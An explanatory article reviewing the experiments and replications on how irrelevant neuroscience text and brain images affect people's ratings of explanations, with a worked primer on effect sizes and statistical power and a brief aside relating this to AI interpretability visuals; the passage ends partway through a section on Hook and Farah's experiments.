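# The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations and brain images: the experiments, the replications, and what they imply for AI interpretability visuals

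## What the effect is and how it is measured

The seductive allure effect is a finding from psychology that people rate an explanation more highly when it includes neuroscience, even if the neuroscience is irrelevant to the explanation's logic. Many commentators have made a related claim about images, that readers trust research more when a brain scan accompanies it, even if the scan only repeats what the text reports. Both bear on the broader question of whether content that adds no evidence can make a claim more believable because it appears to show the mechanism.

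The founding studies, both printed in 2008, tested two separate claims, one about words and one about pictures. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations and showed no pictures. McCabe and Castel (2007), in *Seeing is believing*, which went online some months before print, added brain pictures to articles that were about brain research in every version. Readers could respond to either the words or the pictures without responding to both. Writers often combine the two claims anyway. MindBlog's *Selling brain science neurorealism* (2007) discussed an experiment on scan pictures alongside one on sentences about the brain and used one word for the credulity in both. A later replication paper, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, likewise describes a single effect of "neuroscience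 explanations and brain imagery".

Two effects need to be distinguished. The *seductive allure effect* is the rise in ratings of an explanation when irrelevant neuroscience text is added to it. The *brain-image effect* is the rise in ratings of a claim when a brain picture that adds no evidence appears beside it.

### What a brain image is

Most of the pictures at issue come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. When neurons in one spot become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries the oxygen, contains iron whose magnetic properties differ slightly depending on whether oxygen is bound. Aguirre's *Functional neuroimaging* explains that the scanner detects this magnetic difference and researchers infer neural activity from it. The signal trails the activity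 by several seconds and looks the same whether the neurons are exciting their neighbours or inhibiting them.

To turn this signal into a picture, the scanner first divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, each holding many thousands of neurons, and measures them all every one to three seconds. The raw slices are grey and fuzzy. Researchers correct them for head movement, heartbeat and breathing, then calculate how reliably each voxel's signal rose and fell with the task. The red-to-yellow colouring shows the strength of that statistical association. With about 100,000 voxels, a few will score highly by chance, so researchers discard everything below a threshold. They also blur neighbouring points together and lay the result over a much sharper scan of the brain's anatomy. *From 'blobs' to mental states* (Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains that the coloured "blobs"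 represent statistical properties of small volumes of tissue.

*Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (Roskies, 2007) explains how brain images differ from photographs. A photograph shares visible properties with its subject, such as shape and colour, but brain activity has no visible properties for an image to share. Viewers can also understand most photographs without knowing what the photographer had in mind. Brain images almost always show the signal during one task minus the signal during another. Changing the comparison task can produce a very different picture from the same raw data for the main task, and viewers can't tell from the picture which comparison task the researcher chose. They also can't tell an image of one brain from an average of many people's brains that software has warped to a common shape.

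None of this makes fMRI unreliable. Roskies regards it as a good guide to where in the brain activity changes. Aguirre defends each processing step on scientific grounds but is bothered by how the steps look in combination. The blobs match the folds of the brain in smoothness and scale, so they look like part of its anatomy, and a viewer can easily mistake the result of one experimental comparison for a fixed feature of the brain.

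### The warnings before 2008

In 2005 the bioethicist Eric Racine, with Ofek Bar-Ilan and Judy Illes, coined the term "neuro-realism" for press coverage of brain scans that makes a phenomenon "uncritically real, objective or effective in the eyes of the public" (quoted in McCabe and Castel). One of their examples (repeated by MindBlog) was a *Boston Globe* article about high-fat foods activating reward centres in the brain, which implied that a scan was needed to confirm that fatty food is pleasurable.

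In *Brain Imaging*, the same researchers, Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes, coded 132 press articles about fMRI from 1994 to 2004. They judged 79% of them uncritical in tone. Two-thirds did not explain how the technique works, and only 14% mentioned its limitations. The researchers concluded that fMRI seemed to offer the public "visual proof" about the nature of the mind. The study did not test readers, so it cannot establish that a picture changed anyone's mind.

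Many scientists took that last step for granted. Hook and Farah's *Look Again* (2013) collected fourteen publications from 1996 to 2007 that had described neuroimaging as "seductive", "dazzling" or "alluring". One pair of authors on the list feared that scans were so attractive that lawyers could easily misuse them in court. According to Vice's *The Seductive Allure of Neuroskepticism*, commentators in this period called brain imaging unusually persuasive "because it made sense", before any study supported them. Roskies was more open than most about the lack of evidence. The argument about photographs assumes that non-specialists see brain images as photographs, and Roskies called this an empirical matter and offered only "informal inquiry" in its favour.

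The psychologist Paul Bloom's claim is less clearly untested. In 2006 Bloom complained that fMRI's hold on people's attention was influencing funding decisions, tenure posts and the popular imagination, and Hook and Farah quote this passage among the untested claims. But Language Log's *Preventing Explanatory Neurophilia* lists Bloom's article as a popular presentation of the Weisberg study, which was published two years later. So Bloom did have an experiment to point to, although it tested sentences and the complaint was largely about pictures.

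### Ratings, designs and effect sizes

An invented experiment shows how the effect is measured. Suppose psychologists have found that people remember a shopping list better after reading it aloud than silently. An experimenter tells 200 readers about this finding. Half then read this explanation: "Reading aloud helps because it makes the items easier to recall." This is a *circular explanation* because it gives the finding as its own cause. The other half read the same sentence followed by "Brain scans show that this involves the hippocampus, a region known to support memory." The addition is *superfluous neuroscience*. The hippocampus does support memory, but that doesn't explain why reading aloud works better than reading silently. Each reader rates their explanation from 1 to 7. The plain version averages 3.8 and the version with the hippocampus averages 4.4.

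The meaning of a result depends a good deal on what the experimenter asked. A *satisfaction rating* records how satisfying or good the reader finds the explanation. An *agreement rating* records whether the reader thinks the conclusion is true or the reasoning is sound. McCabe and Castel asked students how far they agreed that "the scientific reasoning in the article made sense", on a four-point scale. Hook and Farah used the same statement with a slider from 0 to 100. In the shopping-list experiment, readers already know that the finding is true, so a higher satisfaction rating does not mean that they have come to believe something false. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to quality. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews evidence that people like longer explanations, and ones that merely attach an empty label to what they are meant to explain. The hippocampus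 version is longer than the plain one, and its length alone might account for some of the 0.6 points.

The example uses a *between-subjects* design, in which each person sees one version. In a *within-subjects* design, each person sees several versions, usually attached to different findings, and the experimenter compares each person's ratings with one another. Differences in how generously people rate then matter much less, but readers can compare the versions too. Some will guess what the experiment is about, and some will notice that the brain sentence adds nothing to the explanation, which they might have missed if they had read it alone. Between-subjects designs are closer to ordinary reading, where people don't see the same article with and without its brain scan.

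The difference of 0.6 points is a *raw effect size*. Raw effect sizes are hard to compare across studies, because 0.6 points is a larger difference on a seven-point scale than on a slider from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation of individual ratings, which measures their spread. The result is the *standardised effect size*, written *d*. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, *d* is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. A variant called *g* shrinks *d* slightly to correct for an upward bias in small samples. If ratings follow a bell curve and *d* = 0.4, a randomly chosen reader who saw the hippocampus sentence gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 61% of the time. This falls to 54% when *d* = 0.13 and 50% when there is no effect.

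Testing another 200 readers would produce a somewhat different estimate. A *confidence interval* shows this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the effect. Here the 95% interval around 0.4 runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.68. Because the range excludes zero, researchers would call the result statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that if the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time.

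When researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis, the confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect. A *prediction interval* gives the range where the true effect in a new study would probably fall, and it is wider than the confidence interval when the effect varies between studies. The average can be clearly above zero while the prediction interval includes zero, which means the effect may be absent in a new experiment with different texts and readers.

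### How many readers an experiment needs

Small effects need large samples, and the arithmetic is short. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *d* (its typical chance error) is about √(2/*n*). A result reaches significance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting there, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors up, or 2.80 in all. Setting *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

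*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*² people per group.

An experimenter needs about 98 people per group to detect *d* = 0.4, the largest effect that McCabe and Castel reported, and about 930 per group to detect *d* = 0.13. A within-subjects design needs far fewer people. If each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, 49 people in total are enough to detect *d* = 0.4, compared with 196 in a between-subjects design.

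A study with too few participants will probably miss a real effect, so a null result from it means little. Any significant result it does produce will be too large. For example, with 25 people per group and a true effect of *d* = 0.13, only an observed *d* of about 0.55 or more counts as significant, so every positive result overstates the true effect at least fourfold. If journals then prefer positive results (publication bias), the published average will be too high as well.

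In *preregistration*, researchers record their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data. Without this record, the shopping-list experimenter could ask whether the explanation was satisfying, well written, convincing, scientific and true, and then report only the question that showed a difference. If the five questions were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 23%.

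Other researchers can then repeat the work. A *direct replication* uses the same materials and procedure, including the same shopping list, sentence about the hippocampus and seven-point scale. A *conceptual replication* tests the same hypothesis in another way. Hook and Farah, for example, wrote new descriptions of research and compared brain scans with photographs and bar charts. If a large direct replication fails, that is strong evidence against the original result. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret because the change of materials may have caused the failure, but a successful one shows that the effect does not depend on one set of texts.

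Experimenters can apply the same tools to artificial intelligence. Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and they often present their results as pictures, such as a heat map over an input or a diagram of a model's circuit. Like a brain scan, such a picture appears to show the workings behind a behaviour, and it depends on processing choices that the viewer cannot see. It might therefore also make people more confident in a claim than the evidence warrants.

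## 2008: brain talk and brain pictures are reported to make weak claims more convincing

The seductive allure effect takes its name from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Weisberg, Keil, Goodstein, Rawson and Gray. They suspected that people find it harder to tell a good explanation from an empty one when both mention the brain. To test this, they wrote a good explanation and a circular one for each of 18 well-established findings from psychology, each in versions with and without superfluous neuroscience.

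### One finding, four explanations

Their printed example is about the "curse of knowledge". Researchers gave people a list of facts that about half the population knows. People said which facts they knew, then estimated what percentage of others would know them. Those who knew a fact guessed too high. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do.

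The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. This process would produce the error that the researchers saw, because people would overestimate how many others know a fact if they knew it themselves, but would have no reason to if they didn't.

The circular explanation is that people "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", and are much better at judging what they know themselves. This restates the finding in vaguer words and doesn't explain why people overestimate what others know rather than underestimate it.

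The other two versions begin with the claim that, according to brain scans, the curse happens "because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry" that scientists have linked to self-knowledge. One then gives the good explanation and the other the circular one, in almost the same words as before.

Weisberg and colleagues followed three rules when they wrote the neuroscience sentences. The brain area had to be one that scientists already associated with tasks of that kind, so that its location would not be new information. The sentence had to be the same, or nearly the same, in the good and circular versions of an item, so that if neuroscience helped the circular explanations more, its details could not be the reason. Finally, the sentence could not change the logic of the explanation. For example, learning that self-knowledge involves the frontal lobes does not help explain why people overestimate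 what others know.

The curse-of-knowledge item may have broken that last rule. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, point out that the added neuroscience changed the grammar of the circular explanation. In the plain version, the restatement comes directly after "because" (the curse happens because people make mistakes about what others know), where it is easy to see that it explains nothing. In the neuroscience version, "because" is followed by the frontal lobe, and the restatement becomes a separate sentence that is no longer presented as a cause, so readers have less to object to. They might have preferred this version even if the inserted words had been about something other than the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also object that the insertion lengthens and interrupts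 the explanation.

The wording also differs in that the plain circular version begins with what researchers "claim" and the neuroscience version with what brain scans "indicate". "Indicate" sounds firmer, which may have swayed some readers.

On its own, this item is also a poor demonstration of the effect. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen rated a German translation of it in class, each seeing one of the four versions. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that they rated the good explanation higher without the neuroscience than with it, and rated the two circular versions about equally low. Weisberg and colleagues averaged their results over all 18 items and reported that people responded to the items fairly consistently, so a different pattern on one item does not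 refute the averages.

### Novices, students and experts

Weisberg and colleagues had three groups of people rate how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from -3 to +3, with 0 as neutral. They told participants that the findings came from solid research and that the explanations might or might not be the real ones, so the ratings concern the explanations and not the findings.

The first group was 81 novices, mostly of college age. Each read good explanations of some findings and circular explanations of others. About half of the novices saw a sentence of neuroscience in every explanation and the rest saw it in none, so none of them could compare explanations with and without one.

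Without neuroscience, the novices easily told good explanations from circular ones, rating them 0.86 and -0.73 on average. With neuroscience, the average for good explanations was nearly the same, at 0.90, but the average for circular ones rose to 0.16. The gap between the two averages shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74.

With the brain sentences added, novices rated the circular explanations at 0.16, just above neutral, and still clearly preferred the good ones. The brain sentences removed most of their dissatisfaction with the bad explanations, so Weisberg and colleagues wrote that neuroscience was "masking" problems that readers would otherwise notice. Masking fits the results better than simple enjoyment of reading about the brain, which should also have raised ratings of the good explanations, since they had plenty of room to rise on a scale that goes up to 3. But the grammatical objection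 from Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also fits, because a good explanation has no circularity for a change of sentence structure to hide.

Weisberg and colleagues then tested 22 students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, at the beginning and end of the semester. Because the group was small, they showed every student all four kinds of explanation. The students rated explanations with neuroscience higher both before and after the course. Unlike the novices, they rated even the good explanations higher when these included neuroscience, although the circular ones gained more. This is some evidence that grammar does not explain the whole effect.

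The students evidently still had the preference after a semester of neuroscience, but it may have weakened. If their two ratings correlated at 0.5, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The last group was 48 experts. Weisberg and colleagues counted anyone as an expert who had an advanced degree in cognitive neuroscience, cognitive psychology or a closely related field, was working towards one, or was about to start one. As with the novices, some experts read only explanations with neuroscience and others read only explanations without it. Experts rated the good explanations lower with neuroscience (-0.22) than without it (0.41). Adding neuroscience did not reliably change their ratings of the circular explanations.

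The experts' ratings help check whether the brain sentences contained real explanatory information that the experimenters had missed, which would have justified the novices' higher ratings. Experts were the people most likely to recognise such information, and they would presumably have rewarded it. Instead, they rated the good explanations 0.63 points lower when the brain sentences were added. The novices were giving credit for material that specialists thought added nothing or made an explanation worse.

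If the added sentences had been neutral padding, the experts' ratings should not have dropped. Perhaps experts dislike padding, or perhaps they objected to what the sentences claimed. The curse-of-knowledge sentence attributes a behaviour to a brain area because the area was active, and activity alone does not establish that. If this is what bothered the experts, the added neuroscience was bad as well as superfluous. The novices were still wrong to reward it, but we would learn less from the experiment about how people respond to accurate but irrelevant neuroscience. The size of the drop is also uncertain because it comes from comparing two different groups of roughly two dozen people each, and a few strict raters in one group would have made a visible difference.

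Weisberg and colleagues wrote that their results were "not necessarily limited to neuroscience or even to psychology". They did not test irrelevant chemistry or economics, so they could not tell whether neuroscience had a special effect. One explanation they suggested was the "seductive details effect", an older finding that interesting but irrelevant details make a text's main argument harder to take in and remember. A sentence about the frontal lobes might similarly distract readers from noticing that an explanation lacks a reason.

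### Television and arithmetic

To study the effect of brain pictures, David McCabe of Colorado State University and Alan Castel of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote three mock news articles of about 300 words each. Each article reported an invented brain-imaging study and drew a conclusion that the data did not support. One, "Watching TV is Related to Math Ability", reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves maths skills.

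Neuroscientists call this kind of error *reverse inference*, reasoning backwards from activity in a brain area to a particular mental process. The temporal lobe contributes to hearing, language, memory and object recognition, so two tasks can activate it for different reasons. Even if watching television and doing arithmetic used the same process, it wouldn't follow that doing one improves the other. Typing and playing the piano both use the fingers, but learning to type doesn't teach someone to play the piano. The remaining articles, "Meditation Enhances Creative Thought" and "Playing Video Games Benefits Attention", also contained reasoning errors.

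Each article appeared as text alone, text with a bar graph, or text with a picture of the brain showing the active areas in colour. In the television article, the graph had a bar for each task and showed similar levels of temporal lobe activation. McCabe and Castel considered the graph and the picture "informationally equivalent" and redundant with the text, but critics later argued that the brain picture contained extra information.

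In Experiment 1, 156 Colorado State undergraduates read all three articles, one in each format. The experimenters varied which article had which format. After each article, the students rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), that it was well written, that the title was a good description of the results, and that the scientific reasoning made sense.

The students rated the reasoning more highly when they saw the brain picture than when they saw text alone (*p* ≈ 0.02) or the bar graph (*p* ≈ 0.004). They rated it no more highly with the bar graph than with text alone. Ratings of the writing quality were higher with either illustration, averaging 2.92 with the brain picture and 2.90 with the bar graph, compared with 2.77 for text alone. The title ratings hardly differed, averaging between 2.55 and 2.60 in all three formats.

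The result for writing quality partly supports McCabe and Castel. The prose was the same in every format, so students must have been giving it credit for the illustration next to it. If the brain picture had only made students more favourable to the article in general, the bar graph should have raised the reasoning ratings too, and it did not. However, the effect on reasoning was small. All three averages lay between 2.5 and 3.0, and McCabe and Castel's graph shows only that part of the scale, which makes the differences look larger than they are. Students leaned towards accepting the faulty reasoning even without a picture.

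### The scalp map and the lie detector

Brain pictures are also more colourful and complicated than bar graphs, and readers might be responding to that. In Experiment 2, McCabe and Castel therefore compared brain pictures with *topographical maps*, which show activity as patches of colour on an outline of the head. The maps are about as complex as brain pictures, but they rarely appear in the popular press, and McCabe and Castel presumed that readers would less easily recognise them as showing a brain. A new group of 128 undergraduates read the television and video-game articles, one with each kind of image, and rated only the reasoning.

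Students rated the reasoning higher on average with the brain picture, *t*(127) = 1.85. Here *t* is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, and 127 is the number of students minus one. With *p* ≈ 0.067, the result misses the usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test, which requires a *t* of about 1.98 for a sample of this size. It would pass a one-sided test (*p* ≈ 0.033), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Researchers normally announce a one-sided test in advance, and McCabe and Castel did not mention one. They used a 5% threshold and treated the result as positive.

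Experiment 2 also had no version without an image, so even if the difference is real, it is unclear whether the brain picture raised ratings or the unfamiliar scalp map lowered them.

For Experiment 3, McCabe and Castel used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which summarised a study reported in *Nature* and, in their judgement, contained no errors of reasoning. The 108 participants were undergraduates at Colorado State and UCLA. This time the design was between-subjects, so only some students saw a brain picture beside the article. For half of the students, the article ended with a paragraph of criticism from a researcher who doubted that the technique could detect real criminals.

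McCabe and Castel also changed the main question, asking whether students agreed "with the conclusion that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector" instead of asking about the reasoning. Students who saw the brain picture agreed more, by 0.26 points on the four-point scale (*p* ≈ 0.03). The picture again made no difference to how well students thought the title fit, but the criticism lowered the average title rating from 2.41 to 2.07.

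The three experiments produced six sets of ratings in all, which did not move together:

| Experiment | Students | What they rated | Ratings with the brain picture | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | Article well written | Higher than text alone, about the same as the bar graph | – |
| 1 | 156 | Title describes the results | No difference | – |
| 1 | 156 | Reasoning made sense | Higher than text alone and the bar graph | 0.26 |
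| 2 | 128 | Reasoning made sense | Higher than the scalp map, but only in a one-sided test | 0.20 |
| 3 | 108 | Title is a good summary | No difference | – |
| 3 | 108 | Agreement with the conclusion | Higher than text alone | 0.40 |

It made sense for McCabe and Castel to focus on the ratings of reasoning and conclusions, since those come closest to measuring credibility. How well a title fits an article doesn't depend on the picture beside it. But they did not preregister the experiments, which was normal at the time, so there is no record of which ratings they planned to treat as decisive. The main question also changed between Experiments 2 and 3, so Experiment 3 is less of a repetition than it may seem.

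The largest effect size, 0.40, is also very uncertain. With about 54 students in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large one. If the true effect were exactly 0.40, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 55% of the time.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, split McCabe and Castel's raw data by whether the article included the paragraph of criticism. The picture's effect was larger among students who read the criticism (*d* = 0.56) than among those who did not (*d* = 0.31, which was not significant). This doesn't fit well with the idea that pictures make readers less critical, because the criticism should have given readers a reason to resist the picture. Chance is the most likely explanation, since each combination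 of picture and criticism had only about 27 students, and McCabe and Castel's own test for an interaction found none.

### Why the two studies are not interchangeable

McCabe and Castel thought brain pictures persuade because they offer "a tangible physical explanation for cognitive processes". Most evidence about thinking is indirect, but a picture of an active brain seems to show thinking as a physical event. They added that non-specialists are unlikely to realise that fMRI evidence is also indirect.

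McCabe and Castel had read Weisberg and colleagues' paper before it was published, and they noticed that the results differed. Words about the brain had improved novices' ratings of only the bad explanations. Brain pictures seemed to improve ratings of articles whether or not they contained errors. McCabe and Castel speculated that added text affects how people deliberately evaluate an explanation, while a picture affects a less conscious process, but neither study measured anything that could confirm this.

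The contrast between flawed and sound articles is also weaker than it looks because, as Michael and colleagues note, McCabe and Castel did not vary the quality of the explanations. Their flawed articles appeared in Experiments 1 and 2 and their sound article in Experiment 3, which had a different topic, question and design. Testing whether pictures help bad arguments more than good ones would require a good and a bad version of the same article, each shown with and without the picture. Weisberg and colleagues used this kind of design to test neuroscience sentences rather than pictures.

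The studies also used different baselines. Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that mentioned the brain with ones that did not, whereas McCabe and Castel measured the effect of adding a brain picture to text that was already full of neuroscience.

McCabe and Castel suggested that this might be why their effects were "not large". If mentioning the brain already raises ratings, a picture can add less. They also thought that readers had seen so many brain scans in the press that the text alone might bring them to mind. Michael and colleagues raise a similar possibility. The idea is reasonable, but it makes the claim about pictures harder to refute, because a small effect, or none, could mean that the text had already persuaded readers.

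Neither paper tested whether adding a brain picture makes people more convinced by an ordinary psychological explanation with no mention of the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues note that the early attempts to repeat the picture experiments did not test this either.

Among novices, the brain sentences raised ratings of circular explanations by 0.89 points on a scale six points long, or about 15% of its length. The brain picture in Experiment 3 raised agreement by about 9% of the length of its scale. This difference does not show that words are more persuasive than pictures, because the first group rated how satisfying an explanation was, while the second judged whether a lie detector works.

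### How later writers merged and overstated the findings

The simplification began before either paper was in print. In October 2007, a few weeks after McCabe and Castel's article went online, Colorado State University (2007) issued a press release headlined "Brain Images Make Cognitive Research More Believable". The university wrote that people are "more likely to believe findings from a neuroscience study" when a coloured brain image accompanies the report. It also described the students as rating their agreement with the articles' conclusions. That was true of the lie-detector article, but the students who read about television and arithmetic had rated whether the reasoning made sense, and a reader can find an argument reasonable and still doubt its conclusion. The university did not mention that the effects were small or that the title ratings had not changed.

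The same release quotes McCabe hoping that the findings would make people think harder before making sensational claims based on brain imaging. McCabe and Castel were more ambivalent in the published paper, where they wrote that persuasive pictures could also help by giving cognitive research more credibility with a public whose views affect funding.

Other researchers went further than the press release. Michael and colleagues collected examples from journals in several fields, though they say that McCabe and Castel did not overstate their own results. In an education journal, Hinton and Fischer (2008) wrote that a brain image makes "both educators and scientists" more willing to believe the statements it accompanies, but McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates. In a medical journal, Smith (2010) wrote that brain images "can be extremely misleading". Effects of 0.20 to 0.40 do not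 justify the word "extremely", and the 0.40 came from an article that McCabe and Castel had chosen because its reasoning was sound.

Some writers treated the two papers as if they had made the same comparison. *The Appeal of the Brain in the Popular Press* cites both for the claim that brain images and neuroscience language convince people more than results that do not mention the brain. This accurately describes the comparison that Weisberg and colleagues made, but not McCabe and Castel's, because all of McCabe and Castel's articles referred to the brain. A reader of this citation would think that someone had compared brain pictures with ordinary psychology and found the pictures more convincing.

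Warnings about practical risks also combined the two findings. Hook and Farah quote Marks (2010), who argued that neuroscience is especially open to abuse in national security because of "the seductive allure of neuroscientific explanations and colorful brain images". The phrase joins the title of the paper on neuroscience explanations to the subject of the paper on brain images. In McCabe and Castel's experiments, the images had changed average ratings by a fraction of a point. Hook and Farah describe how their article, which had more than 200 citations by 2013, nevertheless lent support to much stronger attacks on brain imaging. Poole (2012), for example, compared fMRI pictures to religious icons that "inspire uncritical devotion".

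A writer who cited both papers as evidence for the power of brain pictures seemed to have two independent studies, but only one had shown participants a picture. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the picture effect. When they had trouble reproducing it, they searched the published literature for a replication and found none.

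## From 2009: the brain-image effect shrinks when others test it

Other researchers cited McCabe and Castel's experiments for about four years before anyone published an attempt to repeat them. An earlier follow-up tested only whether some kinds of brain picture persuade more than others.

In *Different clues from different views*, Keehner, Mayberry and Fischer (2011) used five images from the neuroscience literature: a whole brain, an "inflated" brain with its folds smoothed out, a single slice, a "glass brain" with activity inside a transparent outline, and a topographic map of the scalp. 31 non-experts rated the images' complexity and realism, including how three-dimensional they looked. Another 122 novices then read five invented neuroscience articles, each with a different image, and rated the scientific reasoning. The experimenters varied which image went with which article.

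Keehner and colleagues found that articles received higher ratings when their image looked more three-dimensional. Perceived complexity had a weaker and less regular relationship with the ratings. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* names the whole brain and the inflated brain as the more convincing images and suggests that complexity was the reason, but the result for three-dimensionality was clearer.

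Even that result is uncertain. Hook and Farah point out that Keehner and colleagues tested four properties of the images, and that the effect of three-dimensionality was significant only without a correction for the number of tests. The study also had no version without a brain image, as Michael and colleagues note, so it cannot show whether even the most convincing image made an article more credible than text alone.

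Gruber and Dickerson (2012), in *Persuasive images in popular science*, gave 183 undergraduates one of four versions of an invented news story, "Scientists Can Reconstruct Our Dreams". One version had no image. *The Not So Seductive Allure of Colorful Brain Images* (Neurocritic, 2012), a post by a pseudonymous neuroscience blogger, describes the illustrations in the other three as an fMRI image, an artist's picture of a human head against a swirling background, and a still from the science fiction film *Minority Report*. The students' ratings of the story's reasoning, credibility and authority did not differ significantly between the versions.

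This null result is weak evidence by itself. With about 46 students per version, the experiment had about a 50% chance of missing an effect of 0.40, the largest that McCabe and Castel reported.

### Ten repetitions of the lie-detector experiment

Michael and colleagues ran a much larger test, repeating McCabe and Castel's Experiment 3 ten times with 1,971 people in all. They chose that experiment because it had produced the largest effect and because it compared people who saw a brain picture with people who saw none.

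Participants thought the study was about visual and verbal learning styles. They read the BBC article on lie detection, either with or without a picture of activity in the frontal lobes, and rated their agreement with the article's conclusion on the original four-point scale.

Six of the ten experiments recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The rest recruited university students, high-school pupils and members of the public. All online participants had to pass an attention check.

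Michael and colleagues left the article's closing paragraph of criticism out of their first five experiments. They included it in the other five to give the effect its best chance of reappearing, because the picture had made more difference in the original data among students who read the criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Number | Critic quoted | Rise in agreement with the picture (points) | 95% interval |
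|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical Turk | 197 | No | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| 2 | Undergraduates | 75 | No | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.48 |
| 3 | High-school pupils | 45 | No | 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.39 |
| 4 | Mechanical Turk | 368 | No | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |
| 5 | Psychology students | 529 | No | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| 6 | Mechanical Turk | 113 | Yes | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| 7 | General public | 68 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
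| 8 | Mechanical Turk | 191 | Yes | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |
| 9 | Mechanical Turk | 194 | Yes | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.37 |
| 10 | Mechanical Turk | 191 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.17 |

In four of the experiments, people who saw the picture agreed slightly less than people who did not. The difference was significant only in Experiment 7, and barely (*p* = 0.048). The two largest effects came from experiments with 68 and 75 people, while the experiment with 529 people found an effect of 0.04 points. Chance alone would produce this kind of pattern, because estimates from small samples vary more around the true value.

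Michael and colleagues combined their ten experiments with the original data in a meta-analysis. The picture raised agreement by an average of 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14 (*p* = 0.07). McCabe and Castel had found a rise of 0.26 points. As a share of the scale's length, the effect fell from about 9% to a little over 2%. Including the original experiment raises the average. The ten new experiments alone give about 0.04 points, with an interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.11.

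The results varied between experiments no more than chance could plausibly explain, so there is little sign that the picture works only on some groups. Age and education made no difference. The effect seemed larger in the three experiments on paper than in those online, but the statistical tests did not support a real difference. Quoting the critic also made little difference. The average effect was about 0.07 points with the quote and 0.02 without it, a gap well within the range of chance.

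These figures also suggest how McCabe and Castel could have found a much larger effect without doing anything wrong. The pooled effect equals a *d* of roughly 0.11 to 0.13. With about 54 people per group, the original experiment had only about a 10% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.13. The observed effect had to reach about 0.38, three times that size, to be significant, and McCabe and Castel's was 0.40. Michael and colleagues' ten experiments together had 1,006 people without the picture and 965 with it, enough to detect an effect of 0.13 reliably.

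### Why the picture might do so little

Michael and colleagues found their result surprising because other research shows that pictures can affect what people understand and believe. A diagram of a bicycle pump, for example, helps people understand and remember how the pump works. Pictures can also bring related ideas to mind more easily, and people tend to take that ease as a sign that a claim is true.

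Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan does neither for most readers. Someone who doesn't know how fMRI works or where the frontal lobes are can't connect the picture to anything familiar, so it may be no more helpful than "an ink blot". If they are right, brain pictures should have more effect on people who know some neuroscience, but their experiments did not measure this.

They also considered whether the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. A general loss of faith is unlikely, because irrelevant neuroscience text still raised ratings when they repeated part of Weisberg and colleagues' study. But people might have grown used to brain pictures in particular, which had become common in the press.

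The ten experiments also can't rule out that the text had already persuaded readers, since both versions of the article were about brain scans.

### The information in the picture

Even if McCabe and Castel's original effects were real, readers may have had a good reason to trust the articles with brain pictures more. McCabe and Castel treated their bar graph and brain picture as equally informative, but Martha Farah and Cayce Hook of the University of Pennsylvania disputed this in a short essay.

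The bar graph in the television article showed the total activation in the temporal lobe for each task. Two tasks could produce bars of the same height while activating opposite ends of the lobe. The brain picture showed the location and shape of the active areas, which looked similar for watching television and doing arithmetic. The article based its argument on the two tasks producing similar brain activity, so the picture supported it better than the graph did. The scalp maps in Experiment 2 were also less informative than the brain pictures, because they estimated the activity between 21 widely spaced electrodes.

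Matching patches of activity still don't show that television improves arithmetic, but students could give a higher rating without accepting that conclusion. They rated whether the reasoning made sense, and one bad argument can be slightly better than another. We therefore can't tell from McCabe and Castel's first two experiments whether students responded to the look of the brain picture or to what it showed.

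The objection is less convincing for Experiment 3, in which the students judged whether brain imaging can work as a lie detector. A picture of active frontal lobes is hardly evidence that it can. But Michael and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times and found that the picture had little effect.

### Scans against photographs and bar charts

Critics had claimed that brain pictures attract public interest and research money, as well as making weak arguments look sound. In *Look Again*, Hook and Farah tested these claims with three experiments on Mechanical Turk, involving 988 people in all. Besides asking about the reasoning, they asked readers how interesting, surprising and innovative the research was, and whether it deserved taxpayers' money. Each person saw only one type of illustration.

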